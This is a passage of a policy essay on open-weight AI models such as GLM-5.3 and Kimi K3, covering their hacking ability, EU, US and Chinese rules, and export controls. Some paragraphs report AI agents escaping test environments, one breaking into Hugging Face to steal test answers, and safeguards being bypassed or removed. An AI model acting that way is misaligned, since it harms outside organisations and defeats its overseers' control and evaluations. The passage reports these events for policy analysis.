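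The sensible baseline for judging GLM-5.3's marginal risk is what attackers can actually get from closed models with safeguards and access rules in place. GLM-5.3 added almost nothing compared with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had limited that model to selected organisations, so most attackers could not use it. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits, but in tests with their safeguards switched off. Against the sensible baseline, GLM-5.3 did add risk, so the marginal-risk test supports some of Seger's caution.

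AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable, but someone could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

There is less evidence of actual harm. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, writing on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Ament and colleagues made no claim about whether open models would help attackers more than defenders overall.

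### How each release moves the baseline

The Chrome flaws in the joint British and American test of K3 came from ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how far a model gets towards a complete attack. The leading open models improved quickly on it in the summer of 2026.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 21.4% | CAISI |
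| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54.4% | Z.ai |

The first score is from CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, and the second is from a later evaluation in which CAISI found K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2. The third is Z.ai's own figure, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Differences in how Z.ai and CAISI ran the test may account for some of the last jump.

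If each developer had compared its model with the best open one then available, Moonshot would have found an increase of about 11 points and Z.ai about 22. Anyone comparing August with June would have found an increase of 33 points in less than eleven weeks. A series of releases can therefore add a lot of risk even if each release looks acceptable to the company making it. Once GLM-5.3 was public, another open model with the same score would have seemed to add nothing on this test.

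Adding closed models to the baseline makes the steps look smaller still. CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1 percent and GPT-5.5 at 40.7 percent, both higher than K3, so K3 added nothing by that comparison. But CAISI tested the closed models without the screening that ordinary customers face, so K3 could still be more useful to an attacker whose requests OpenAI or Anthropic would block.

Zhang notes that people often struggle to agree on a baseline, which makes marginal risk easy to misread. I think the right baseline depends on who is deciding. A company cannot undo its competitors' releases, so it is reasonable for it to consider only the risk its own model would add. A government considering a rule for many companies should count the risk from all the releases the rule could actually prevent.

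### The breach of Hugging Face

Defenders also use open models, sometimes because closed ones refuse to help. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and gained access to some internal datasets and login credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company then used AI to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

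Hugging Face staff first tried to analyze the log with leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure instead. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and none of the attack data or the credentials in it left the company.

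Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself, and its account gives no sign that GLM-5.2's Chinese origin mattered. CAISI had just judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it was released. Hugging Face advised other organisations to have a capable model they could run themselves ready before an attack, but it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

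At that point Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack came from its own closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced refusals and without its usual screening. They escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

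Keeping the weights private had not kept the models under control, but it let OpenAI deactivate and encrypt the prototype afterwards and restrict researchers' access to it. If the intruding model had been open-weight, its developer could have done nothing about other people's copies.

OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its hacking-capable models. This is a partial alternative to open weights because it can prevent refusals like those Hugging Face met, but a defender needs approval first and must still send sensitive data to another company.

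In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that restrictions on closed models now hurt defenders rather than attackers. Attackers can run GLM-5.2 in secret, and he expects criminals to start selling access to such models, while most defenders cannot use Mythos. Saxe somewhat overstates the defenders' disadvantage, since Fasano and colleagues report that those with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the breach, so even an important technology company can be left without access until it is too late to prevent an attack.

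Open models also have benefits beyond security. Seger, who urged caution in her 2023 paper, now works at the Tony Blair Institute. She thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they stop power from concentrating in very few hands (Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026)). Marginal risk measures only harm, so a government could find that a release adds some risk and still reasonably accept it.

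### Safeguards that survive modification

A developer would keep more control if it could build safeguards that users could not remove. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide less information that is harmful after users remove its refusals.

OpenAI tried a limited form of data filtering with gpt-oss, removing hazardous biological material and roughly halving several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same cuts. The two did about equally well on biology, so the cuts had little visible effect. The researchers saw a possible consolation in this, since attackers might not gain much by adding more biology data either.

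Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues got better results in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering more thoroughly. Their models resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats and showed no apparent loss of other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, which is a serious weakness when models can search the web. They had only 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/400 as many as Kimi K3.

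Filtering is less promising for hacking, because a model needs to understand software flaws to repair them. AISI judged in July 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, but that a combination of measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access could reduce the risk. Developers would have to build any such protection into a model before publishing it, so it would not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

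## How do rules for frontier developers treat open and foreign models?

Only the developer can add a safeguard that has to be in a model before its weights are public, so it matters which developers the rules apply to. The European Union has a binding law that, as written, covers open and foreign models. California and New York also have binding laws, but their compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The US federal government relies on voluntary reviews and has left open models out of them. Chinese developers have made voluntary promises in China.

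### Open models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives four basic duties to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The provider must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two.

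To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the model's weights and basic information about it, under a licence that lets people freely use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission (2025) interpreted this strictly in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. A developer that charges for commercial use is making money from the model and loses the exemption, as the trade site PPC Land reported.

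By that standard, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open are not open source, because their licences require some larger businesses to reach a separate agreement first. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such condition, so the company can probably claim the exemption even though it also sells access to the same models on its own servers.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Regulators presume this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities. Whether or not the weights are public, the provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

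The table applies these rules to four open-weight models, using the compute estimates given earlier.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Licence | Likely position in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | MIT | Copyright policy and data summary only |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | MIT | The same, or full duties if the true figure is slightly higher |
| Kimi K3 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Moonshot's own | Full duties |
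| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta's own | Full duties, but only from August 2027 |

The EU AI Act gives developers two more years to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This extension covers both Llama and DeepSeek-R1.

V4-Pro is so close to the threshold that a small error in the estimate would move it from the two lightest duties to the full set, even though the model would be no more dangerous. The Commission could avoid this by designating V4-Pro directly, but it would first have to show that the model's abilities justified the designation.

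### Developers outside the EU

The Act applies to providers outside the EU if they offer their models there, as *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explained to readers of the Chinese business news service Yicai. Posting a model for download counts as offering it. A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU unless its model is open source and below the systemic-risk level. Moonshot therefore probably needs a representative for K3, while DeepSeek may not need one for V4-Flash.

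Some developers try to avoid EU rules through their licences. Tencent, for example, has excluded the EU from the licences of several of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes over the provider's duties. This closes a loophole, but it gives the duties to a company that may know little about how the developer trained the model.

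### When a modifier becomes the provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens "only in exceptional circumstances". Even then, the company's duties are limited to the modification, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

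For Kimi K3, a third of the estimated compute is about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice what Moonshot used to pre-train K2, so hardly any company that customises K3 will reach the threshold. The threshold is lower for smaller models, and for K2 it would be about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor might have passed a threshold of that size when it turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2, but ordinary fine-tuning would fall far below it.

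The one-third rule spares thousands of small companies a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Someone who removed K3's refusals and published the result would not count as the modified model's provider, because removing refusals takes far less compute than training a model.

The rules treat the original developer differently. Orrick notes that later training by the same company is part of the same model's life cycle, however much compute it takes. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more reinforcement learning, so it counts as K3, and the extra compute is added to K3's total. Moonshot therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

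### The code of practice and the first enforcement

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last for models with systemic risk. The European Commission offers companies that sign it less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them.

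Twenty-six companies were on the first list of signatories to the code in August 2025 (Kroet (2025), for Euronews). The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha and Mistral among those that had signed by January 2026. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed. TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the list in 2025.

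Nationality fits the pattern of who signed the code better than openness does. Mistral and Meta both publish model weights, but Mistral signed, while Meta objected to the code as too restrictive. A Chinese company's failure to sign is not evidence that it is breaking the law.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and order corrections, according to the law firm WSGR's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider or order it to take a model off the market. Such an order could stop Moonshot from offering K3 in Europe, but it would not remove the copies that Europeans already have.

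The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions. In early September, the compliance firm Nemko Digital was still waiting to see whether the Commission would name the companies.

In October, it emerged that the EU AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, relaying a Euronews report). The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the EU AI Act covered the incidents.

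No public report up to early December names a Chinese developer as the target of a request or a fine. The full list of companies that received the August requests is not public, so some may be Chinese. But the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it had urgent questions for two American companies known to have had serious incidents.

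European companies could help the office find problems with Chinese models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets a company that has built a product on someone else's model complain if the model's provider has broken the rules. A German start-up that built on K3 could report Moonshot for failing to supply documentation, but only if the documentation mattered enough to the start-up to risk trouble for a supplier it depends on.

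### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

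The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting other people modify or copy it. The law also makes no distinction by nationality, so a Chinese laboratory could count as a frontier developer. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance easily exceed its $500 million revenue threshold. MiniMax and Z.ai earned far less than that in 2025, so they would have only the lighter duties.

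K3 used only about a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP. But if training compute rose sevenfold again for Moonshot's next model, K4, as it did from K2 to K3, K4 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and make Moonshot a frontier developer under California law. The state would then have the problem of collecting any penalty from a company in Beijing.

Companies that only host or customise a model have few duties under SB 53. The threshold for being a frontier developer counts the compute used for both the original training and any later modifications, but a company that started from K3 would still have to add about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach it, three and a half times what Moonshot used for pre-training. Fireworks and other American hosts can therefore sell access to K3 without becoming frontier developers.

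New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law closely, including its $500 million revenue threshold. One difference is that developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The version that New York's legislature had passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. Under that wording, the American accusation that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable would have mattered for K3's legal status as well as for trade policy. But New York would have had to prove the distillation, and the federal government has not published proof.

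These state laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury says a bipartisan draft bill that appeared in Congress in June 2026 would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown how good AI was becoming at hacking. The order tells officials to develop classified tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model". It does not use a compute threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether each model qualifies.

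*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that hospitals, banks and other important organisations have time to repair their systems. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a licence requirement.

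This approach is closer to Anderljung and colleagues' danger-based definition than to the British one, because a model qualifies by what it can do. However, it covers only one danger, and the test is secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order itself did not define a covered frontier model, and warned that the scheme could miss models if developers declined to take part or if officials wrote the criteria too narrowly.

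The order does not distinguish open from closed models, or American from foreign developers. An open model like GLM-5.3 could plausibly have passed a test of hacking ability.

### The August framework leaves out open models

White House officials presented the detailed framework to a group of companies on 4 August 2026 but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the framework said it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also cites three people familiar with the policy who said that open models were exempt.

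The framework combines the two definitions from 2023 and adds a third condition. To qualify, a model must be dangerous, among the best of its day, and closed. GLM-5.3 meets at most the first condition.

The exemption covers American open-weight models such as Ergo and Muse Spark Open. It seems to cover Chinese ones too, because the framework reportedly excludes open models as a group and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said that officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

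It is less clear how the framework treats a model closed only briefly, as K3 was before Moonshot published the weights. A review before release has to rely on the developer's plans for the weights, which can change.

### Should open models be exempt?

Hoefer argued that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models, because it depends on companies wanting to cooperate with the US government. That argument is convincing for Moonshot and Alibaba but does not justify exempting Amazon or Meta, which have good reasons to cooperate.

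The argument for the American developers is stronger. A government review can delay a release and add costs that small companies find harder to bear, while open models give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. Nvidia and the Little Tech Association had campaigned on the value of open models when officials were considering restricting Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

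The review is also less voluntary than it looks. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which took them off the public market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. If so, the exemption protects open developers from secret and possibly arbitrary decisions.

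Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that some of the companies that benefit worried that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues against the exemption in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy thinks Meta should not be able to skip a review of Muse Spark 1.2 just because it plans to publish the weights. He adds that Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

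A common reply is that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This is true but not very persuasive, since a closed model's developer can control fine-tuning and close abusers' accounts.

The executive order calls for a test of a model's capabilities, not its safeguards. Because users can remove an open model's refusals, it is more important to know in advance what the model can do without them. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss before releasing it. The 30 days' notice would also be more valuable for an open model, because defenders cannot count on the developer to withdraw it if something goes wrong.

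Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a boost. It probably has little effect on competition between American and Chinese open models, because neither group faces a review. American companies with closed models have more reason to complain, since they may have to wait a month while a Chinese competitor publishes a model of similar strength.

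The US government tests Chinese open models, but usually after they are on sale. K3 was a partial exception because Moonshot held back the weights for eleven days. The delay allowed the American and British institutes to publish their joint assessment of the model's hacking ability a few days before the weights were released. Moonshot had not agreed to a review, and the governments had no say in the release date.

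### What changed on 29 September

Trump signed an executive order and a separate agreement with technology companies on 29 September 2026. The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The agreement has more substance. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of protection:

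- controls on the models' capabilities and behaviour, during training and afterwards
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest

The voluntary safety pact signed by Trump and AI CEOs creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)).

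The accord calls for companies to have controls in place regardless of what the government decides about a particular model. Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, and Mascellino mentions no exemption for open models. The accord may therefore cover some of the American open models that the August framework leaves out. But neither Amazon nor any Chinese company signed it.

Neither document settled which models the August framework covers. Two weeks later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) included this among its questions, and the government still had not published the framework.

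### What Chinese developers have promised at home

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close links to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, organised the commitments.

DeepSeek signed safety commitments with a Chinese body a month before it published R1 and surprised Western governments.

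The commitments resemble the ones American companies made at the White House in 2023. Signatories promised to set up safety teams, test models with red teams, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their safety practices and support research on the risks of advanced systems. Unlike the companies that signed at Seoul, they did not promise to define a level of risk at which they would withhold a model. A company can therefore publish the weights of a very capable model without breaking the commitments, provided it tests the model first.

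Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, filled part of this gap in July 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers misuse for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and the loss of human control over AI. Its "yellow line" thresholds are early warnings that a model has some of the abilities needed to cause serious harm, and its "red line" thresholds mark risks that society should not accept.

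A developer can release a model normally if it is below the yellow line. If the model is between the yellow and red lines, the developer should add safeguards and limit who can use it. If the model is past the red line, the developer should stop deployment and, if necessary, development. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and Western models in 2025 and found none past a red line, but we can learn little about GLM-5.3 or K3 from results that old.

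The yellow zone is difficult for a company that publishes weights, because it cannot limit who uses a downloaded model. A developer that followed the framework would have to keep a yellow-zone model closed, at least for a time. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a small step of this kind, whether or not the framework influenced it. The framework is advisory, so no Chinese company has to adopt it.

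China also has binding rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, but they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and deal mostly with content. They do not cover an American company that runs Kimi on its own servers for American customers.

### Four cases

The table shows how the main rules apply to a closed American model, an open American model, an open Chinese model, and an American company that modifies K3 and sells access to the modified model without publishing it. It assumes that Anthropic used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train Claude Fable 5.2, which is likely but not publicly confirmed.

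| Rules | Claude Fable 5.2 | Amazon Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Company that modifies K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full duties | Full duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, otherwise basic ones | Probably full duties | Only if it adds over a third of K3's compute |
| EU code of practice | Developer signed | Developer signed | No sign that Moonshot signed | Only if it signs |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Covered | Only above 10²⁶ FLOP | Probably not covered | Only if the total passes 10²⁶ FLOP |
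| US framework of August 2026 | Fits the reported definition | Exempt as open | Exempt as open | Possible, if state-of-the-art and a security risk |
| US accord of September 2026 | Developer signed | Amazon did not sign | Moonshot did not sign | Only if it signs |
| Chinese commitments | No | No | Voluntary at most | No |

The last column implies an odd result. An American company could take K3, which is exempt from the federal framework, improve its hacking ability and sell it as a closed service. The new model might then be eligible for a government review, even though most of its capability came from K3, which anyone could still download. If the company published the new model's weights, the exemption would apply again.

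### Openness, nationality or size?

The clearest gap in the American federal framework is its exemption for models with published weights. Amazon's Ergo is exempt for this reason, though it might have fallen outside the framework anyway, since it was about six months behind the best closed model and may not count as state-of-the-art. K3.1 Pro is a clearer example of the gap, because Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models when Moonshot announced it. If an American company had built K3.1 Pro and kept it closed, the model would have been an obvious candidate for review.

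In Europe, openness makes much less difference. It removes some paperwork below the systemic-risk level and nothing above it. The state laws ignore it.

None of these rules explicitly exempts foreign developers, but a developer's nationality affects whether anyone can enforce them. The EU can fine Moonshot but may struggle to collect if the company has few assets in Europe. The American framework relies on developers choosing to cooperate, so extending it to open models would bring in Amazon but probably not Moonshot. Either openness or nationality is enough to keep K3.1 Pro out of the American framework.

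The gaps in California's and New York's rules come from size thresholds. K3.1 Pro probably falls outside the rules because Moonshot used too little compute to train it, and an American company that trained the same model with the same compute would fall outside them too. Size is also why most companies that modify models have no provider duties in the EU.

The thresholds are the easiest part for legislators to correct. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. The White House could rewrite its framework to include American open models without waiting for Congress. Redefining "frontier developer" would have little effect on Moonshot, because the American framework needs Moonshot's consent and the EU would still have to make the company comply.

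## Can governments restrict the release or use of open weights?

Changing the definition of "frontier developer" would not make it easier for the US or the EU to enforce rules against Moonshot, which is based in China. But governments can use export controls, sanctions and rules about what their own agencies buy without a developer's cooperation. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to get two closed models switched off within hours. These tools are much less effective against weights that people have already downloaded.

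### Why export law leaves published weights alone

Under American export controls, a company that wants to send a controlled item abroad has to apply for a licence from the Commerce Department, which considers who will receive the item and what they will do with it. Those questions make little sense for a file that anyone can download, and the export regulations generally do not apply to published technology and software.

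According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, argued in June 2026 that putting weights on a public site such as Hugging Face counts as publishing them under American law. They concluded that US regulators would find it hard to stop Chinese models from spreading.

The Biden administration kept the exclusion in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025. The framework created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models, and required a licence to export them anywhere in the world. It did not cover models with published weights, so a developer could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the exclusion left most open-source AI development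 outside the controls.

The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang had found no government replacement for it by August 2026.

The framework would not have helped restrict Chinese models. It was meant to keep American weights from reaching rivals, and export controls cover things that leave the United States. DeepSeek's R1, published a week after the framework, and Kimi K3 came into the country from China.

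### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that the company would need a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which is the same model with some safeguards lifted. The requirement also covered access by foreign citizens inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

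Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, late the same night.

An official told Axios that the government had acted after another company claimed it had bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it did not. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it a detailed written case. The official thought the models might have to stay locked down for a few weeks while the government strengthened its own defences. By September, Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.1.

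Answering a foreign customer's questions may not count as exporting a model, since the weights never leave the server. But Anthropic faced penalties for refusing to comply, and it complied before anyone could challenge in court whether this was an export.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people in many countries would probably have had copies by the time the letter arrived three days later. Anthropic could have taken down only its own copy. The government could still have punished the company or tried to stop its next release. But even its power to stop a release in advance is less certain for open weights, because publication takes a model out of the export rules. The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill that never reached a floor vote in either chamber, would have explicitly given the Commerce Department that power.

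The directive also gave companies outside the United States a reason to want open weights. Anyone who had built Fable 5 into a product lost access to the model overnight because of a dispute between Anthropic and Washington. Lutnick's letter had no effect on companies running an open model on their own hardware.

### Washington's argument over Kimi K3

American officials had been discussing limits on Chinese models for at least a year when Moonshot announced K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas from 2025:

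- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office considered an official warning about Chinese AI companies.
- The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
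- Commerce circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models, using its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of them had left by July 2026, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new argument. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that on the day Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) took such comments to mean that the White House wanted to preserve open development while being tough on China. Doing both is hard when most of the best open models are Chinese.

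David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed companies wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". One source told Axios that every three to five months, those companies or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models.

OpenAI took the opposite position in public. On 24 July it joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 28 other companies and organisations in a statement, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Xinhua, China's state news agency, summarises it in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models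 creates single points of failure. They also asked officials to punish unlawful copying without restricting distillation in general.

More than 230 other companies and organisations later backed the campaign, according to Lawfare. Many signatories had an interest in the outcome, though this does not make their arguments wrong. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out servers. Most of the signatories' arguments were against a ban. MacCarthy agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea, but thought the campaign had "overshot its mark" if it meant that open models should be exempt from rules on reducing risk.

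Some opponents of open weights called such models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that a free competitor discourages companies from investing in the next frontier model. They predicted that the state would end up providing AI as a public service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that this misunderstands how markets create value, and that policymakers should preserve a mix of open and closed models. The worry about investment is reasonable in theory, since Moonshot charges half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. But a year and a half of strong Chinese releases had not stopped Western companies from spending enormous sums on data centres.

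### What each option would do

The table covers the main options, including two that came up later in 2026. An outright ban on downloading is there for comparison.

| Option | Who would have to comply | Could the government enforce it? | Effect on risk outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone supplying American technology to the developer | Fairly well for chips, poorly for downloads | Might slow the developer's next model |
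| Sanctions | Americans who do business with the developer | Well, where a host needs the developer's agreement | Might reduce the developer's income |
| Liability for hosts | Companies running Chinese models for American customers | Well, because the main hosts are known | Almost none |
| Supply-chain rules | American companies covered by the rules | Only if they know what is in their software | Almost none |
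| Federal purchasing ban | Agencies and contractors | Only if they know what is in their software | Almost none |
| Compulsory disclosure | American companies using Chinese models | Partly, since private use is hard to see | Almost none |
| Official warning | Nobody | Not applicable | Some, if foreign users heed it |
| Ban on downloading | Everyone in the US | Very poorly | Almost none |

The Entity List does not seem to cut off American access to listed companies' models, although Axios's source said it effectively would. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is already on the list, yet Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs GLM-5.2 and Kimi in its products and has cut its AI spending nearly in half. The list mainly limits what a company can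 get from American suppliers. A listing would probably make it harder for Moonshot to train K4, but it would not remove K3 from anyone's servers.

Sanctions might do more, depending on how much control the developer keeps through its licence. K3's licence requires large hosts to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. If the Treasury barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, those hosts could not make or keep that agreement and would probably have to drop the model. DeepSeek's MIT licence doesn't require an agreement or a payment, so the same sanction against DeepSeek would affect companies hosting its models much less.

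Liability would also restrict Chinese models through the companies that host them. No hosting company can honestly guarantee that a model with trillions of parameters is secure, so most would presumably stop offering Chinese models, even if the order were not formally a ban. Large customers could still download the weights and run the models themselves, and smaller ones could use a foreign host.

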